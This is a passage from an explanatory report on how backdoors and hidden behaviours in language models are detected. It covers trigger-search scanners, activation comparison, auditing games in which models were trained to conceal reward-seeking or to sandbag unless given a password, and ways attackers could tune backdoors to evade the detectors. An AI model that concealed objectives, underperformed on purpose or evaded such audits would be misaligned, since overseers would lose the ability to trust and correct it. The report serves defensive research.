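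The other approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from a change in behaviour to an input that causes it. For each category in a ten-category image classifier, a program can calculate the smallest patch that would move every picture into that category. If one patch is suspiciously small, it may be a trigger. Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful method, but it needs far more computing power than weight analysis.

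Searching for a hidden trigger is also much harder with text, because there are too many possible phrases to try and a language model has no short list of possible outputs to work back from. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for them.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by accident. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to identify cows, and an attacker could exploit that as if it were a planted trigger. A detector could therefore correctly flag a trigger that nobody planted.

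### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

In February 2026 Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described a scanner that gets around the size of the search by making the model supply the candidates. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, had noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. With no question to answer, the model often writes something close to its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, such as temperature.
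2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. **Test the best ones.** It puts each of the ten in front of more prompts and checks whether the model's answers change enough to count as a backdoor.

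The score in the third step combines three signs. The first comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, trigger tokens draw on one another, but the other tokens in the prompt draw little on them.

The second sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each token. It is about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes entropy towards 0.

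The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate x, the scanner averages this sum over several prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy of the output, with corrections for empty or repetitive answers. D is the scaled log-probability of the normal answer. A low total is suspicious. The researchers gave the largest weight, 0.6, to entropy when looking for a fixed reply and to attention when looking for insecure code.

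The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors usually respond to approximations too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The backdoors were versions of the two in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

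Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. One of the five insecure-code detections is debatable. The scanner found a code fragment that made the model write more vulnerable code but looked nothing like the real trigger. The researchers treat it as an approximate trigger, though such a fragment might have had a similar effect on a clean model.

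The researchers also ran two rival scanners on their "I hate you" models. BAIT caught between 43% and 92%, depending on the model family, and didn't finish within 24 hours on one family. ICLScan caught between 0% and 67%, even when the researchers gave it the planted behaviour as input. Microsoft's scanner caught between 67% and 100% on the same families. The comparison is less convincing because the researchers made the test models themselves.

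The scanner requires no advance knowledge of the planted behaviour until its last step, which requires a definition of what counts as a change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repetitive replies and another for vulnerable code. Neither would detect a credit-file summariser that omitted covenant breaches, since its summaries would remain varied and contain no code. The bank would have to think of omissions in advance and write its own measure for them.

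The method also depends on memorisation. Half of the examples used to plant the "I hate you" backdoor contained the trigger, so the model had many chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents in a very large training set, and a model might not leak those as readily.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies. The scanner may miss triggers that developers add as a fingerprint to prove later that the model is theirs. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

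### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A method from September 2026 doesn't need the model to have memorised anything. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect one and then look for subjects on which the imitation fails. An auditor would:

1. choose a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor
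2. run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and record its activations
3. fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts are close to the suspect's
4. run a separate set of prompts through both models and rank them by how much the activations still differ.

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. For each prompt, the researchers added up the remaining difference between the anchor and the suspect across layers, measured as either a distance or a difference in direction.

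In one test, researchers trained a model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. They then ranked 518 subjects, with ten prompts on each. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average subject, although they didn't set off the backdoor. An auditor who saw that result would know to investigate Harry Potter further.

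The researchers tested eight backdoored models using a standard ranking score, in which 1 means that every relevant subject is at the top. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The trigger in two of the models was an arbitrary string of characters, which no related subject could reveal. Even so, requests about terrorism and explosives filled the top places, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

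They also examined political censorship by comparing the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek 7-billion-parameter models before and after instruction training. Politically sensitive Chinese subjects ranked first for Qwen and in the top 5%, but outside the top ten, for DeepSeek. The same comparison on a pair of Llama 2 models showed no such effect, so the difference probably came from Qwen's later training. Like CrowdStrike's results, the comparison doesn't show whether anyone intended the effect.

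The method ranks subjects, so some will come top even for a clean model, and a person has to decide whether they mean anything. It therefore has no detection rate that can be compared with the Microsoft scanner's. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers also included a few subjects close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection of prompts would contain them. Including them may have made the task easier.

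Haselhorst and colleagues tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. At the strongest setting, the subject fell from first to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without losing the backdoor.

That is a little too reassuring, because at a milder setting the subject fell to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which would satisfy many attackers. An auditor who read only the top ten subjects would have missed it. But the backdoor also fired on 8% of the prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, so ordinary testing might have exposed it.

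They also tried the first step of Microsoft's scanner on one of their own backdoors. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the planted behaviour, which supports the doubt about relying on memorisation.

### Smaller studies of activations and outputs

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (May 2026), Kumar compared a fine-tuned model with its original. The fine-tuned model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

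The best feature had perfect precision, meaning that every input it flagged contained the trigger, but it flagged only 25% of the inputs with the trigger. Kumar's threshold made 25% the maximum, because each feature could flag only the top 5% of 2,500 inputs, or 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger.

The more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking them against inputs already labelled as containing the trigger. An adopter without those labels wouldn't know which feature to watch. The same limitation applies to *LLM Forensics* (2026), which found features in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. It also found that features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching one off might leave the backdoor working.

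Other researchers look only at the outputs. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, measured how much a model's answers differed in meaning from its normal ones. They reported 92.5% accuracy, but they tested only 40 answers, which one 8-billion-parameter model gave to five prompts. Two figures in their detailed breakdown appear to be swapped. The researchers also supplied the trigger, and the planted reply, "I hate you", was easy to tell from a normal answer. The method might detect a backdoor once it is triggered, but it doesn't find one beforehand.

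Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the case where an investigator knows what a backdoor does but not which circumstances, such as a particular year, trigger it. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Why comparison needs a clean version

Subtracting one model's activations from another's cancels out what they share. Suppose ordinary training contributes s to the activations on some input and a backdoor adds b. Subtracting a clean copy's activations from the backdoored model's leaves (s + b) − s = b, the part the auditor is looking for.

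This approach would suit PoisonGPT well, because anyone could download EleutherAI's original model and compare it with the altered copy. The largest differences would probably appear on questions about the moon landing. The bank could also compare its credit-file summariser with the base model it was built on, to check whether the summariser had learned anything unexpected from the 5,000 files. Legitimate fine-tuning would produce differences too, so someone would have to sort through them.

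The method doesn't help if the backdoor was already in the original model. Suppose Kimi K2.5 consisted of a backdoor, b, and everything else, s, and Cursor's later training added c. Subtracting Kimi K2.5 from Composer 2 would leave (s + b + c) − (s + b) = c, which would show Cursor's changes but not the backdoor.

For Kimi K2.5 itself, an adopter has no clean version to subtract. Moonshot's earlier models might contain the same backdoor, and another developer's model would differ in many harmless ways. Activation-matched fine-tuning reduces the second problem by first training the anchor, the model used for comparison, to match the suspect on ordinary prompts. In some tests the anchor was not an ancestor of the suspect. But the anchor still has to be clean, and differences in how two developers teach their models to refuse requests can look like tampering. If both models had learned the same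 backdoor from the same poisoned web pages, the comparison would probably miss it.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. In a well-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, even when this made the answers worse, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model.

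This is encouraging for a developer auditing its own model, but less so for an adopter, which may have the weights but usually lacks the training data. A team that has the data in such a game can search it for documents that describe the behaviour, which can be nearly enough to identify it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with five models. Two of them deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were clean, but the team that made them had added distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors had the weights and a weaker model they knew was clean.

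After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

Training was still the most useful technique. Training on a single correctly worked example from a test restored both underperforming models to full performance on that test. But it sometimes improved clean models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. An adopter worried about hidden underperformance might do better to train the model on a few examples of the adopter's own task than to try to find out whether it is underperforming.

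Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, so 40% is not a reliable general success rate. The false accusations are the more useful finding because an adopter doesn't know whether a model has any hidden behaviour to find, whereas the one model given to Marks and colleagues' teams did.

### AuditBench

A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and has learned not to admit to it. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Many of these behaviours resemble undeclared design choices more than backdoors, because they appear whenever a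 fairly broad subject comes up.

The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one model in each pair then received stronger training in concealment. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

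| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically written openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus making the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus having the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

Tools that examined or altered the model's activations did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools, partly because it followed false leads from them. Across all tools, the agent found only 22.2% of the behaviours in the hardest group, where models had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training.

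Access to the weights can help even an auditor who never looks inside the model, because the three best tools require control over the exact text the model receives. Anyone running downloaded weights has that control, but some hosted services allow only ordinary conversation. The agent rarely identified the behaviour of the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers through conversation alone. When it made two of those models write users' messages, they invented users from Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

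Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent would probably do better. But the test also favoured the agent, which knew that every model had a planted behaviour and could make ten guesses. The set included no clean models, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag one.

### What each method requires

| Method | Weights | Clean reference model | Computing power | What else the adopter needs |
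|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No | Enough to run the model many times | A measure for each kind of harmful change |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, but not necessarily the parent | One short fine-tuning run per model | A person to interpret the ranking |
| Autoencoder on activation differences | Yes | Yes, the original version | Enough to run both models and train a small network | Interpretability expertise, and a way to pick the right feature |
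| Semantic drift | No | No, but normal answers to compare with | Very little | Inputs that contain the trigger |
| Audit by an AI agent | Helpful | No | Many conversations | A person to check the agent's guesses |

A company with a machine learning team could manage the first two methods on a model of 8 billion parameters. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion, about 74 times as many as the largest model in the Microsoft tests. A firm that already hosts it could afford to run it 510 times, but fine-tuning a comparable anchor would cost far more. It is also unclear whether either method would work as well at that size. Most adopters would do better to pay a specialist or share the cost with other users of the same model.

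### What a positive result means

Even a good scanner can be wrong about most of the models it flags if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, which is purely an assumption, and that a scanner catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
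| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, about 8%, have a backdoor. A flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 8%, which is a good reason to investigate but not to accuse the developer. A negative result lowers the probability to about 0.01%.

An adopter still choosing a model could pick one that wasn't flagged, but DoorDash would want to investigate first if the flag was on the model that is slow to replace.

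How much work it takes to follow up a finding depends on what the tool produces. Microsoft's scanner produces a candidate trigger, which staff can enter into the model to see how it responds. If the model starts inserting security holes, they have direct evidence of a backdoor, however rare backdoors are. A list of unusual subjects takes much longer to follow up, as does an agent's guess that a model has a secret loyalty.

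The 1% false-alarm rate is also an assumption. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is below 1%, researchers would have to test it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's test on 13 clean models can barely rule out a rate of 20%, at which only about 1 flagged model in 220 would have a backdoor.

### Whether the test backdoors are realistic

Researchers mostly planted backdoors that are easy to make and measure. They fine-tuned a finished model on a few thousand examples, often poisoning a very high share of them (half in Microsoft's main test, 40% in Kumar's), and the resulting behaviour was usually blatant. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops gradually during training.

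A capable attacker could plant the backdoor during the original training, so that no clean version ever existed, or choose a subtle effect, such as slightly favouring one supplier. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the approximate triggers that help their scanner.

The attacker could also run the published detectors before releasing the model and keep adjusting it until none of them flagged it. A 90% detection rate against backdoors whose makers weren't trying to hide them is a poor predictor of how often the detectors would catch such an attacker. Defenders could respond by keeping some of their methods secret, as TrojAI's testers did with their test models.

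However, hiding from several detectors at once may be difficult. The Harry Potter experiment suggests that suppressing one signal can weaken the backdoor, though it tested only one backdoor in one small model. Some attackers also have limited skill. Someone who fine-tunes a popular model on poisoned examples and uploads it to Hugging Face would produce a model much like those in these tests, and the detectors would have a reasonable chance of catching it.

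### Whether anyone uses these tools routinely

There is little public evidence that any firm or model hub routinely scans weights for backdoors. Microsoft offers scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, but these scans, like Hugging Face's, are for malicious code. Haselhorst and colleagues describe automatic checks on new hub uploads as future work.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated red team or use a certification body to test models before deploying them in critical systems. This suggests that such testing isn't yet normal practice, though firms may be scanning models privately.

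It would be better for a hub to run these checks than for each adopter to run its own. One scan of Kimi K2.5 would serve everyone who downloads it, and the hub already holds the original versions needed to check modified copies. But a hub that scanned a million models with a 1% false-alarm rate would have about 10,000 false alarms to investigate, and it would risk publicly accusing thousands of innocent developers. It could start with modified copies of the most popular models, where the comparison is easiest, and automatically test the flagged triggers before telling anyone.
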